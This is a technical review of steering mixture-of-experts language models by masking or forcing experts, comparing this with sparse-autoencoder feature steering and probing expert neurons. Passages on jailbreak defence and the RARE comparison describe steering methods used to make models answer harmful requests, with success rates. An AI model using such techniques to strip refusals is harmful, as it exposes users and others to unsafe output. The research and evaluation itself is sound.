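MCTest is also a weak check on side effects here. Its questions are about short stories in the prompt, so a model that had lost some of its stored knowledge but read documents more closely could do as well as before. Fayyaz and colleagues also report no comparison with equally active experts chosen at random. Random damage could plausibly make a model worse at remembering that Apple developed the iPod, and that alone would raise its score on documents that contradict its memory. The missing comparison still matters less for a gain in faithfulness than for a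 loss of ability, since random damage would rarely make a model better at following a document.

*Routes of Reasoning* (2026) applies the technique to newer models, including Gemma-4-26B-A4B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It forces on at most k experts in a layer, because a larger number would have to compete with each other for the k places.

### Learning a mask from router scores

SteerMoE counts how often each expert is selected, so it ignores an expert that always just misses the top k. It also discards the order in which the experts ran. MASCing, by te Lintelo and colleagues, adds a bias to each expert's router score and uses both the near misses and the order to choose the biases.

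The researchers run many prompts through the model, record the router scores of every expert in every layer for each token, and note whether the model's reply showed the desired behaviour. They then train a surrogate, a small network that predicts the behaviour from the scores alone. The surrogate is an LSTM, which reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running memory of it. During training, they add random offsets to the scores so that the training data includes the kind of shifts a mask would cause.

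Next, they keep the surrogate fixed and search for biases that would make it predict the desired behaviour:

$$b^\star = \arg\min_b\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} -\log f(\tilde{s}_m) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{l,i} |b_{l,i}|.$$

Here $\tilde{s}_m$ is the set of all router scores on prompt $m$ after adding the biases, $f$ is the surrogate's probability for the desired behaviour, and $b_{l,i}$ is the bias for expert $i$ in layer $l$. The last term penalises large biases, which pushes most biases towards zero. The researchers delete biases of size 0.1 or less, multiply the rest by an overall strength, and apply them while the model reads the prompt but not while it writes its reply.

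One target behaviour was political neutrality, for which te Lintelo and colleagues took 1,500 questions from international opinion surveys and asked each in five phrasings, such as "Which option do you personally choose, and why?" Two language models judged whether the reply took a position. The researchers gave the surrogate political questions on which the model had taken a position and others on which it had not, so that the surrogate would not simply learn to recognise politics.

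They tested four models on questions held out of the training data. On average, the share of questions on which a model took no position rose from 31.8% to 75.4%. The increase was smallest for Mixtral (46.4% to 63.6%) and largest for Qwen3-30B-A3B (20.2% to 84.3%). The steered models typically said they had no personal opinion and then gave neutral information. Their refusal rate on harmless questions outside politics also rose by up to 4.5 percentage points, and their average accuracy on three general benchmarks fell by 3.1 to 4.1 points. The largest losses were mostly in following detailed instructions.

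The results depend heavily on the mask's strength. At up to three quarters of the strength used in the search, Qwen3 took no position on about 21% of the political questions, the same as without a mask. At 1.25 times that strength, it took no position on 90.8%. At 1.5 times, it also declined harmless questions 50 percentage points more often, and at twice the strength, 22.4% of its answers were incoherent. Top-k selection explains the threshold. A large enough bias changes which experts run for nearly every token, whatever the subject.

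MASCing can only strengthen something the model already sometimes does. The researchers left out three models that already avoided political positions, because a surrogate needs examples of both behaviours.

### Shuffled masks

Unlike Fayyaz and colleagues, te Lintelo and colleagues tested whether it matters which experts the mask acts on. They kept all the biases of a finished mask but reassigned them to other experts. A *global random mask* spreads the biases across all layers. A *layer-wise permuted mask* moves them only among the experts in their own layer, so each layer keeps the same set of biases. The table gives the percentage of successes, averaged over three shuffles for these two controls. It covers neutrality and jailbreak defence, in which the model has to keep its responses safe throughout a conversation designed to elicit unsafe ones.

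| Behaviour and model | No mask | MASCing | Global random | Layer-wise permuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality, Phi-3.5-MoE | 34.3 | 78.1 | 33.8 | 58.9 |
| Neutrality, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20.2 | 84.3 | 19.4 | 27.6 |
| Jailbreak defence, Phi-3.5-MoE | 57.6 | 80.8 | 51.6 | 56.3 |
| Jailbreak defence, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 47.2 | 89.2 | 41.1 | 45.7 |

The global random masks did not make either model more neutral, so disturbing the router is not enough by itself. But in Phi-3.5-MoE, the layer-wise permuted masks raised neutrality by 24.6 points, more than half of MASCing's gain of 43.8, even though the biases were on the wrong experts. In Qwen3, they achieved only about an eighth of MASCing's gain on that model.

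For Phi-3.5-MoE, much of the effect comes from intervening in the right layers. "I have no personal opinions" may be a stock reply that the model gives when something disturbs its processing at a certain depth. Nothing similar appears in jailbreak defence, where the permuted masks did slightly worse than no mask. The second control was needed to show that how much the individual experts matter depends on both the model and the behaviour.

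Neither control accounts for how often the router selects each expert. A shuffled mask may put a negative bias on an expert that the router hardly ever selects, where it has almost no effect. The original mask probably acts on experts that are already in use or close to the selection threshold, so it may change more selections than a shuffled mask with the same biases. Ruling this out would require comparing masks that change the same number of selections.

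The researchers also replaced the surrogate with simpler ones. A linear model given only the average router scores predicted with 78.5% accuracy whether Phi-3.5-MoE would stay neutral, compared with 87.2% for the LSTM. But the mask derived from the linear model had no effect, with 33.8% neutral replies against 34.3% without a mask. An LSTM that received the tokens in random order predicted neutrality with 83.0% accuracy, but its mask produced only 41.2% neutral replies. Finding experts whose scores predict a behaviour is therefore much easier than finding experts that control it. Engmann and colleagues' failure to identify important experts from routing statistics also supports this conclusion.

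This may be why SteerMoE did poorly when te Lintelo and colleagues tested it on jailbreak defence. Across seven models, it raised the average defence success rate from 52.5% to 58.4%, while MASCing reached 83.9%. However, te Lintelo and colleagues developed MASCing themselves, and they tested both methods on multi-turn conversations, which Fayyaz and colleagues had not designed SteerMoE to handle.

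Another variant of MASCing reached 69.0%. Its surrogate was given only a record of which experts ran, and its mask forced experts on by setting their scores to infinity. Because both the surrogate's input and the masking changed, we can't tell how much of the drop comes from the forcing. This forcing is also cruder than SteerMoE's, which raises a forced expert's score only just above the router's highest score.

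### Masking a language

Languages are an easier target than safety or neutrality, because it is easy to check whether a reply is in French. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, looked for experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B specific to a single language. They recorded how often the router selected each expert on the same reading passages in ten languages. They counted an expert as exclusive to a language if it was among the 15 experts in its layer used most for that language and the language accounted for more than 40% of the sum of the expert's ten selection rates.

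An expert can count as "exclusive" under this criterion without being exclusive to one language. An expert that the router selects on 20% of French tokens and on 3% of the tokens in each of the other nine languages passes with a score of 43%. An expert for both French and Italian could also pass, because Italian was not one of the ten languages.

The researchers masked each language's exclusive experts before selection, in five early, five middle or five late layers out of 48. They then tested the model on MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems translated into many languages. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, and how often the replies were in the right language, when the masked experts were those of the language the model was working in.

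| Language | Correct: no mask | Early masked | Middle masked | Late masked | Right language: no mask | Late masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 84.8 | 53.6 | 84.0 | 72.4 | 97.6 | 24.8 |
| Swahili | 54.8 | 6.8 | 48.0 | 20.4 | 90.8 | 85.6 |
| German | 88.8 | 85.6 | 90.0 | 90.4 | 86.0 | 12.4 |
| Japanese | 85.6 | 82.8 | 86.0 | 82.8 | 74.8 | 50.8 |
| Spanish | 92.8 | 92.4 | 92.8 | 91.2 | 95.6 | 90.4 |
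| French | 86.4 | 87.2 | 86.4 | 88.0 | 88.0 | 3.6 |
| Chinese | 90.0 | 84.4 | 90.0 | 87.6 | 95.2 | 89.2 |
| English | 92.8 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 98.8 |

The most striking result was for French. With its late French experts masked, the model solved as many French problems as before, but only 3.6% of its replies were consistently in French. Masking these experts hardly changed the language of its replies in the other seven languages. The late experts seem to help put an answer into French but contribute little to working it out. Chen and colleagues found the same in a translation test, where masking the late experts sharply reduced the share of output in the requested language, even when the model only had to repeat a text without translating it.

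When experts in the early layers were masked, the model still replied in the right language, but in Bengali and Swahili it often misread the problem and distorted its conditions. Masking experts in the middle layers had little effect in any language. Chen and colleagues conclude that the early layers interpret a language, the late layers produce it, and the middle layers do work that all languages share.

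This division of labour is plausible, but the experiment is weaker evidence for it than the table suggests, because the masks differ in size. The middle layers contain far fewer exclusive experts, so the masks there remove fewer experts. Masks for languages such as Spanish are also small, because these languages have few exclusive experts in any layer. Masking the same number of random experts at each depth would show how much mask size contributes to the results.

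The averages also understate the side effects. Masking the early Bengali experts lowered accuracy in the other seven languages by an average of 2.7 points, mostly because Swahili fell by 20.4 points, from 54.8% to 34.4%. Masking the early Swahili experts lowered Bengali accuracy by 12 points. The two languages are unrelated and use different scripts, so shared vocabulary can hardly explain this. Both are scarce in training data, and perhaps the router sends unfamiliar text of any kind to some of the same experts. In that case, "Bengali-exclusive" is the wrong label for those experts, even though Bengali uses them most.

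### Borrowing experts from English

If a model's middle layers do work that all languages share, routing Bengali more like English in those layers might improve the model's performance in Bengali. In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared routing on translations of the same texts in four models, including OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b. Routing was most similar to English in the middle layers, and the models better understood the languages they routed more like English. In OLMoE's middle layers, the correlation between distance from English routing and reading accuracy was between −0.80 and −0.95. It was much weaker in gpt-oss-20b, between −0.40 and −0.60.

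The correlation could reflect training data, since more text in a language would improve both its routing and the model's accuracy. To test for a causal link, Bandarkar and colleagues intervened on the router. To identify experts for mathematics, they took how often the router selected each expert on English mathematics problems and subtracted how often it selected that expert on general text, a score like SteerMoE's. Then they promoted the high-scoring experts in the middle layers while the model solved problems in other languages. They did the same for medicine.

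On the Bengali version of MGSM, accuracy rose from 0.776 to 0.824, which is 12 more problems out of 250. This was one of the better results. Gains were usually 1–2%, but fairly consistent across three models, two tasks and more than 15 languages. Interventions outside the middle layers, or on experts specialised in non-English languages, only made the models worse.

Chen and colleagues tried a similar idea on Qwen3 and obtained similar gains. They raised the scores of middle-layer experts that the router often uses for English or Chinese, with a larger increase for experts more closely tied to the chosen language. Steering towards English improved average accuracy on a mathematics test in six languages from 80.8% to 82.7%. Accuracy in Swahili rose by 7.2 points, and the average gain in the other five languages was 0.8 points. They report these results for the best steering strength, so the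 gains may be somewhat overstated.

Small improvements like these are in one way better evidence than large losses, because almost any heavy enough intervention can make a model worse at Bengali mathematics and very few can make it better. The improvements suggest that the experts the router tends to select for English mathematics can also help with Bengali mathematics, and that the router does not always select them when they would help.

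### Taking part in a behaviour

These results do not show that each steered expert has a single function. Lasy and colleagues argue that an expert in an ordinary model handles a collection of unrelated micro-domains, and such an expert could produce every result in this section. If an expert handles apologies, chess notation and the names of bones, forcing it on can still make a model refuse more often. Tests of refusal, fluency and reading comprehension would not reveal its other uses.

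SteerMoE's ranking can place specialised experts below general ones. An expert that runs on 40% of tokens with the behaviour and 30% of tokens without it scores 0.10, while one that runs on 2% of tokens with the behaviour and never otherwise scores 0.02. Fayyaz and colleagues used the difference between the two rates instead of their ratio because ratios are unreliable when the counts are small. That is sensible for steering, but it means we can learn little from a high rank about whether an expert does anything else. The paper also shows that the experts for safe replies respond mainly to tokens in safe replies, but that comparison covers only refusals and harmful answers, not other text such as recipes or code.

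The mostly modest side effects do not settle the question either, because ordinary models can do without many of their experts on any one test. For the faithfulness experiment, Fayyaz and colleagues switched off 100 of Mixtral's 256 experts and report minimal impact on reading comprehension. It is more likely that the remaining experts can manage a reading test by themselves than that the 100 do nothing except recall facts from memory. Song and Zheng's success in deleting half of a larger model's experts supports this. Passing a test without certain experts is therefore poor evidence that those experts had no part in the ability being tested.

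Steering a model towards the experts for a subject area could be useful even if those experts also handle other subjects. *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* (2026) proposes doing this without any training and reports better results than fine-tuning.

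## How does expert masking compare with steering by sparse-autoencoder features?

Nobody appears to have published a test of expert masking and SAE steering on the same model and task, so we have to judge them by how they work, separate tests of each, and a few experiments that come close to a direct comparison.

### The two methods on one task

Suppose we want gpt-oss-20b to write less about chemistry. We could find the experts the router favours for chemistry and mask them. Alternatively, we could train a sparse autoencoder on the activations of one layer, find a feature that is active on chemistry, and remove that feature's direction from the residual stream.

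| | Masking experts | Steering with an SAE feature |
|---|---|---|
| Training needed | none in an ordinary mixture of experts | an SAE for each layer we want to steer |
| What changes | which experts run | the token's vector, along one direction |
| Strength setting | on or off, or a bias on the router score | any multiple of the direction |
| Side effects | the masked experts' other work is lost, and their replacements add their own | later layers may use the same direction for something else |
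| Works on dense models | no | yes |

Masking an expert also affects many more tokens, on average, than removing an SAE feature. An average expert in gpt-oss-20b processes one token in eight. The SAEs that Lasy and colleagues used for this model have 131,072 features per layer, of which 64 or 128 are active on a typical token. An average feature is therefore active on at most about one token in a thousand, and removing it leaves the other tokens unchanged.

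If we want more chemistry instead of less, SAE steering is simpler, because we can add the same feature direction to any token. Forcing an expert on only makes it process the token, and its output still depends on that token. An expert that handles both chemistry and knitting may well produce output about knitting when the text is about knitting. Rank-1 experts largely avoid this problem.

### Reconstruction error

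The main argument for experts is that they are part of the model, so using them involves no reconstruction error. Park and colleagues measured how much such errors can reduce performance in Gemma 2 2B, a dense model from Google. The intact model averaged 0.571 on the eight benchmarks they also used for Monet. With SAEs on its feed-forward outputs, the average fell to 0.473. With SAEs on its residual stream, it fell to 0.337, close to the score of about 0.32 expected from guessing.

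These losses probably come from using all the reconstructions at once. Each layer then receives an imperfect copy of its input, and another imperfect copy replaces its output. As a rough illustration, if each copy kept 95% of the useful information and the losses multiplied, only 36% would be left after 20 layers. Reconstructing the residual stream should do more damage than reconstructing the feed-forward outputs, because the residual stream is the sum of everything the model has computed so far and a feed-forward output is only one term in that sum.

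Steering doesn't require any of this. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe a common method that sets one feature to a chosen value $\alpha$ and then adds the reconstruction error back. If $z_f$ is the feature's original activation, $d_f$ its direction and $z'$ the list of activations after the change, the new vector is

$$x' = \hat{x}(z') + \big(x - \hat{x}(z)\big) = x + (\alpha - z_f)\,d_f.$$

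The reconstruction cancels out, and only the chosen direction changes. If the feature's activation is 3 and we set it to 0, we subtract three times its direction, $d_f$, and leave the rest of the vector as it was. We can also skip the reconstruction and add a multiple of $d_f$ directly. Park and colleagues' figures are therefore a good argument against replacing a model's activations with reconstructions, but not against steering with SAE features. If the SAE baseline in their experiment on school subjects also used reconstructions, they had already damaged the model before any steering.

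Reconstruction error can still leave part of a concept in place when we try to remove it. Suppose the concept has a strength of 5 along some direction and the SAE feature accounts for only 3 of it. The other 2 are in the error term, so adding the error back to preserve the model's other abilities also restores that part of the concept.

Better reconstruction doesn't necessarily improve steering. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) compared 13 SAEs for the same layer of a Gemma model. Neither their reconstruction error nor the number of features they kept active reliably predicted how well steering with them made the model safer without making it less useful. Very poor reconstruction would presumably still do harm.

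### The cost of training

A clearer advantage of expert masking is that it doesn't require training an SAE. An SAE with 131,072 features for gpt-oss-20b has about 755 million parameters, since it needs two matrices of 131,072 by 2,880 numbers. SAEs for all 24 layers would have about 18 billion parameters, nearly as many as the model itself. Adding a single feature takes only the 2,880 numbers in its direction, but somebody has to train the SAE first.

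Only ordinary mixture-of-experts models have this advantage, because masking their experts needs no preparation beyond counting how often each one is selected (MASCing also needs a small surrogate network). Monet and rank-1 experts require training a whole language model from scratch. Park and colleagues trained each Monet model on 100 billion tokens, whereas Lasy and colleagues trained SAEs on activations from 100 million tokens for OLMoE, which had already been trained on 5 trillion. If the model we want to control already exists, adding an SAE takes much less training than switching to a new architecture.

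SAE steering also works on more kinds of models. Most tests have used dense models, but *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) applied it to a mixture of experts. Each steering vector was built with an SAE from a probe, a simple model that predicts one trait from SAE features. Two of the probes each accounted for about 79% of the variation in their traits, but only one of the resulting vectors affected the model's behaviour. Te Lintelo and colleagues had found the same mismatch between prediction and effect with router scores.

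### Counting the switches

gpt-oss-20b has 768 experts in all, whereas an SAE for just one of its layers has 131,072 features, or 4,096 for every expert in that layer. If we want to control something as specific as chemical formulas, we are far more likely to find an SAE feature for it than an expert.

However, the number of features overstates the number of separate controls. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), only about 25,000 of an SAE's 65,536 features were ever active on the training data. The features' directions also overlap, because a space with 2,880 dimensions has at most 2,880 independent directions, which is still 90 times the number of experts in the layer. The large number of features mainly helps with finding the right direction.

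Monet is an exception. Each of its routing groups has twice as many experts as one of Lasy and colleagues' SAEs has features, although each expert is built from two halves that other experts also use.

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, measured how experts and features are related in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They trained SAEs with 1,048,576 features on the outputs of three of its layers, each of which has 128 experts. Since the layer's output is a weighted sum of expert outputs, they could split the activation of every active feature exactly among the experts that ran:

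$$z_f = \sum_i g_i\,\big(w_f \cdot E_i(x)\big) + b_f,$$

where $w_f$ is the direction the SAE reads for the feature and $b_f$ is a constant. They counted an expert as a main contributor to a feature if it supplied at least a fifth of the feature's positive contributions on average.

In layer 30, 62% of the features had exactly one main contributor and another 23% had two, so masking one or two experts could substantially weaken most features. But the same figures imply that an average expert is a main contributor to about 9,000 features, and masking it would affect all of them. How much this matters depends on whether the features are related. The features of one expert in that layer are mostly about Java and Android, so masking it to remove one Java feature would mainly affect other programming features. This might suit someone who wants to remove Java altogether.

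### How well SAE steering works

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well steering produces the intended effect, using 500 concepts and two sizes of Gemma 2. The steered model had to follow ordinary instructions while working a given concept into its answers. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, adherence to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero. The table gives the averages for some of the methods.

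| Method | What it does | Score (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | asks for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 |
| LoRA | trains a small addition to the model's weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | learns one direction from labelled examples | 0.543 |
| DiffMean | subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it | 0.239 |
| SAE | adds the direction of a feature with a matching label | 0.165 |

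Wu and colleagues' ReFT-r1 also adds a single direction, but scores more than three times as high as SAE steering. So one direction can be enough to steer fairly well, and SAE steering did worse in this test because its features often supplied the wrong direction. Using labelled examples to choose the features made them much better at detecting the concepts but slightly worse at steering, with a score of 0.157.

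Wu and colleagues also found that steering has side effects even when its strength can be finely adjusted. With every method that allowed this, stronger steering made the model follow instructions less well. In the earlier layers they tested, stronger steering eventually made the concept less prominent too.

AxBench acknowledges that poor labels were partly to blame for the SAEs' low scores. The labels came from an automatic procedure that tends to describe individual words and miss more abstract concepts. To find better labels, Jørgensen and Hansen ran Gemma 2 9B on posts from the Stack Exchange forums, where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball", and matched features to tags. They kept up to 50 of the best matches for each forum and tested them with AxBench's method. On several forums, the features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still below prompting.

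This shows that well-labelled features can steer much better than AxBench suggested. It doesn't show that every concept has a good feature, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches and favoured popular topics. They also describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful for research than for products.

Other results depend on the task. In *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025), steering with a single SAE feature made a model write in capital letters 81.6% of the time, compared with 70.1% for an instruction and 65.5% for a difference between average activations. On another task in the same study, the difference between averages worked better than SAE features. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports that features vary widely in how useful they are for steering, and that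 an easily interpreted feature isn't necessarily useful.

AxBench does not include expert masking, but prompting would be a strong competitor to masking too. Asking a model to reply in English is easier than finding and masking its French experts. Masks and SAE features make more sense when a prompt is not enough, such as when we want to remove an ability or find out how the model produces it.

### Steering vectors that change the routing

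In a mixture-of-experts model, adding a direction to the residual stream also changes the router's input. If we add $\alpha d$ to the vector that the router reads, its scores become

$$W_r(x + \alpha d) = s + \alpha\,W_r d.$$

In the layer with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 and k = 2, suppose each unit of $d$ changes the scores by −0.2, −0.3, +0.3 and 0. With $\alpha = 1$, the first two experts still run. With $\alpha = 2$, the scores are 1.6, 0.4, 0.6 and −1, so expert 3 replaces expert 2. This unintended switch makes the layer's output jump, as a large enough bias on the router scores does.

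Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) found in *RARE* that steering can fail because it changes which experts the model selects. On Mixtral, four steering methods designed for dense models succeeded 9.5% of the time on average. When the researchers made the model use the experts it would have selected without steering, the average rose to 51.8%.

Their own method, RARE, removes the part of a steering vector that would change the router's scores in that layer, keeping only the component $u$ for which $W_r u = 0$. In gpt-oss-20b, a layer's router has 32 rows, so this removes at most 32 of the 2,880 dimensions and leaves the rest for steering. Steering can still affect routers in later layers, so RARE also runs the model without steering and uses the result to correct the routing in selected layers.

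Zhang and colleagues compared RARE with other methods for making six mixture-of-experts models comply with harmful requests. This is the closest there is to a direct comparison of steering vectors and expert masks, although the vectors came from contrasting examples and not from an SAE. The table gives average percentages, with accuracy on MMLU as a measure of general ability.

| Method | What it changes | Harmful requests answered | MMLU accuracy |
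|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | – | 8.9 | 77.8 |
| RepE | the token's vector | 18.7 | 65.7 |
| SAFEx | masks experts | 32.0 | 50.1 |
| SteerMoE | forces experts on or off | 46.3 | 64.5 |
| RARE | the token's vector, with routing protected | 53.3 | 67.8 |

RARE did best on both measures, but its lead over SteerMoE is small, and its own developers ran the comparison. Two of the six models answered more harmful requests with SteerMoE than with RARE, including gpt-oss-20b (39.0% against 35.5%). Both methods lowered MMLU accuracy by at least ten points on average. The masks clearly outperformed RepE, an ordinary steering vector without routing protection, so steering vectors don't always work better than masks in a mixture of experts.

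It is also unclear how much of RARE's success comes from protecting the routing. Zhang and colleagues tried five ways of calculating the vector, all with the same protection. The simplest, a difference between averages, succeeded only 21.5% of the time, not much more than RepE. The best reached 53.3% by also accounting for how the activations vary within each set of examples. Testing this vector without protecting the routing would show how much the protection and the method of calculation each contribute.

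Changing a token's vector instead of the choice of experts doesn't guarantee fewer side effects. In one experiment, RARE tried to use its vectors to replace a single fact in the model's knowledge. The model then ranked the new answer above the original in 96.3% of cases, up from 16.8%. But the share of neighbouring facts on which it still ranked the original answer higher fell from 85.0% to 22.9%.

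In the same study, routing depended more on a request's topic than on how the model responded. A prefix that made the model refuse coding or translation requests changed the routing only slightly, while switching between coding and translation changed it a lot. If this holds generally, masking should work better for steering subjects and languages than for steering behaviours such as refusal. But SteerMoE did change refusals, so a small difference in routing can be enough when it involves the right experts.

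The same reasoning should apply to SAE features, since adding a feature's direction also changes the router's input. RARE's projection works on any vector, so it could also keep an SAE feature from changing the routing. But if the feature normally works partly by changing which experts run, the projection would remove that part of its effect.

### Experts as readable as SAE features

*Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compares experts with SAE features in a model where each expert writes to only one entry of the layer's output. Each layer has 768 experts and outputs 768 numbers. The router selects 38 experts, each of which reads the whole input vector, computes eight neurons and produces one number. We can strengthen an expert by adding to its entry, without using an SAE or changing the other entries in that layer.

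The comparison measured how easy the entries and features are to describe. A language model described each one from example passages and then tried the description on new passages, much as in Korznikov and colleagues' test of neurons. The score is higher if the description fits its own entry or feature better than it fits others.

| What the language model described | Score |
|---|---|
| SAE features, Mixture of Wide Experts | 0.556 |
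| Output entries, Mixture of Wide Experts | 0.523 |
| SAE features, dense model | 0.489 |
| Output entries, dense model | 0.375 |
| Output entries, standard mixture of experts | 0.268 |

The experts were about as readable as SAE features from a dense model. The test measured entries, and each standard expert writes to all 768 of them, so the last row is not a score for standard experts.

Gaining this readability removed most of the benefit of having many experts. The new model's loss was 2.417, slightly better than the dense model's 2.452 but much worse than the 2.22 of the standard mixture of experts, which used 3.3% more computation.

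Mankash and colleagues also steered the model. They recorded the values of seven entries on a prompt about right angles, then added those values while the model processed "A rectangle has four". This changed the predicted next word from "sides" to "degrees". In a second test, they used 15 entries to detect hazardous requests and then added a stored pattern of seven values to make the model refuse. The next token began a refusal for 99 of 100 hazardous requests and 9 of 100 harmless ones. The same procedure on the dense model produced refusals for only two of the hazardous requests. Both tests measured only the next token, so they don't show whether the model would go on to write a sensible answer. This model, with readable experts and an SAE trained on the same outputs, would be a good place to finally compare the two kinds of steering directly.

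## Do the neurons and outputs inside an expert stand for single concepts?

There is some theoretical reason to expect the neurons and outputs of experts to stand for single concepts more often than those of dense layers, and Herbst and colleagues claim to have found this in large models.

### Superposition in toy models with experts

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, added experts to the toy models that Elhage and colleagues had used to study superposition. The input $x$ is a list of $n$ features, each of which is usually zero. A router selects experts, and each selected expert $e$ compresses the list into $m$ numbers and tries to recover it:

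$$h^e = W^e x, \qquad \hat{x}^e = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((W^e)^\top h^e + b^e\big).$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The column $W^e_i$ is the direction that the expert uses for feature $i$. Its length shows how strongly the expert represents the feature, and its overlap with other columns shows how much they interfere. A single measure combines the two:

$$D^e_i = \frac{\lVert W^e_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j \big(\hat{W}^e_i \cdot W^e_j\big)^2},$$

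where $\hat{W}^e_i$ is the same direction with length 1 and the sum includes $i$ itself. If a feature's direction overlaps with no other, $D$ is 1 and the feature counts as monosemantic. In the pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found, the sum is 2.5, so each of the five features has a $D$ of 0.4, and together they fill the two dimensions.

"Monosemantic" here describes features, not neurons. With two neurons, two features can be perpendicular to each other but lie at 45 degrees to both neurons. Each feature then has a $D$ of 1, even though both neurons respond to both features. Less superposition in this sense therefore does not guarantee that each neuron stands for a single concept.

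Chaudhari and colleagues compared a dense model that compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions with three mixture-of-experts models that each had 20 dimensions in total. The dense model packed the most features into each dimension, and models with more experts came closer to one feature per dimension, because a feature interferes only with others in the same expert. The dense model recovered its input more accurately at every level of feature sparsity, but the gap shrank as the number of experts grew.

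The paper attributes the reduction in superposition to routing sparsity, but the share of experts in use hardly changed across the three mixtures, which used one of 4 experts, two of 10 and five of 20. The number of experts and their size did change. The measure of features per dimension also divides by the number of active experts. This is right if the usage rates in the formula sum to that number, but the paper also describes them as router weights, which sum to one. If they sum to one, the division alone would make the value for the model with 20 experts five times too low.

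Counts of monosemantic features in individual experts are less encouraging. Chaudhari and colleagues trained 100 models with 100 features and ten experts of ten dimensions each, using one expert per input. Of the 1,000 experts, 461 represented no feature monosemantically, 387 represented one, 138 two, and 14 three or four. That is about seven monosemantic features per model, although each model had 100 dimensions in total, probably because every input has to pass through a single expert's ten dimensions.

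Masking one of these experts would not remove its feature either, because other experts also process inputs that contain it. An expert with one monosemantic feature processed 67% of inputs in which that feature alone was active, but only 18% of those in which it was one of several. The paper describes avoiding superposition entirely by giving every possible set of active features its own expert. With 100 features and up to ten active at once, this would take about 17 trillion experts.

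Lasy and colleagues accept that experts may represent features more cleanly than dense layers do, but argue that this makes the router's choices less clean. Features interfere only within an expert, so interference is lowest when the router groups features that rarely occur together, and these will often be unrelated.

### Looking for one neuron per concept

To test large models, Herbst and colleagues used a method called k-sparse probing (this $k$ is a number of neurons, not of experts). They take tokens with and without some concept, such as digits, and compute how much each neuron's average activation differs between the two groups:

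$$a_j = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[h_j \mid y=1] - \mathbb{E}[h_j \mid y=0]\,\big|.$$

Here $h_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$, and $y$ is 1 for tokens with the concept. They keep the $k$ neurons with the largest differences and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect the concept from those neurons alone. If the probe needs only one neuron, that neuron tracks the concept, whereas needing dozens means the concept is more spread out.

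They measured success with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged tokens that have the concept, and recall is the share of tokens with the concept that the probe flags.

The study covered six dense models and six mixtures of experts. It used 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 elements of LaTeX such as denominators, 20 elements of code such as loops, and 10 simple properties of text such as containing a capital letter. For each concept, the researchers collected 5,000 tokens, half with the concept and half without. They trained probes on every layer of each dense model and on every expert of each mixture, and reported the best result.

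Probes that used only one neuron often came close to their best scores in the mixtures of experts, but scored much lower in the dense models. The gap narrowed as the probes used more neurons. Nearly every concept scored higher in the mixtures. OLMoE also beat OLMo-7B, a dense model that has about the same total number of parameters but uses about seven times as many per token. Mixtral, which uses two of its eight experts per layer, scored noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses eight of 128. Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparser routing makes neurons more monosemantic.

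### How much the probes prove

Reporting only the best probe favours models with many experts, because they have more probes to choose from. The paper describes a training set and a test set but no separate set for choosing the best probe, so the test tokens were probably used both to choose it and to score it. The table shows how large this advantage could be if no model were better than another. It assumes that every probe's true accuracy is 80%, that the probes' errors are independent, and that each expert receives an average share of the tokens.

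| Model | Probes per concept | Test tokens per probe | Typical accuracy of the luckiest probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B (dense) | 32 | 1,250 | 82% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 256 | 312 | 86% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1,024 | 156 | 90% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,144 | 78 | 95% |

Herbst and colleagues found the same order, but here it comes entirely from chance. Real probes differ in quality and make some of the same errors, so we can't use the table to estimate how large the effect was in their study. But sparser routing goes together with more experts and fewer tokens per expert, so the trend from Mixtral to Qwen3 is weak evidence about neurons. The two models also differ in training and expert size.

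A separate problem is that the researchers tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it. They balanced the tokens before routing and do not mention rebalancing them afterward. If 90% of the tokens an expert receives have the concept, a probe that always outputs "yes" has a precision of 0.9, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.95, without using any neuron. Choosing the best expert for each concept would tend to select such experts. In a dense layer, which processes all the balanced tokens, the same probe would score only 0.67.

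It makes sense to leave out tokens that did not reach an expert, because its neurons never run on them. If a neuron would also respond to French words but its expert never receives any, it does not act as a French neuron in practice. The router is therefore responsible for part of the neuron's selectivity, as Herbst and colleagues recognise when they call the router a coarse filter. Leaving out the other tokens also means that recall covers only those that reached the expert. If an expert receives 400 of 2,500 digits and one neuron flags all 400, recall is perfect, but masking the expert would not affect the other 2,100 digits.

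The paper reports no control for the number of attempts or for the filtering. One could control for both by dividing each dense layer's neurons into random blocks, testing each block on a similarly filtered share of the tokens, and reporting the best block. If the dense models still did worse, the case for experts would be much stronger.

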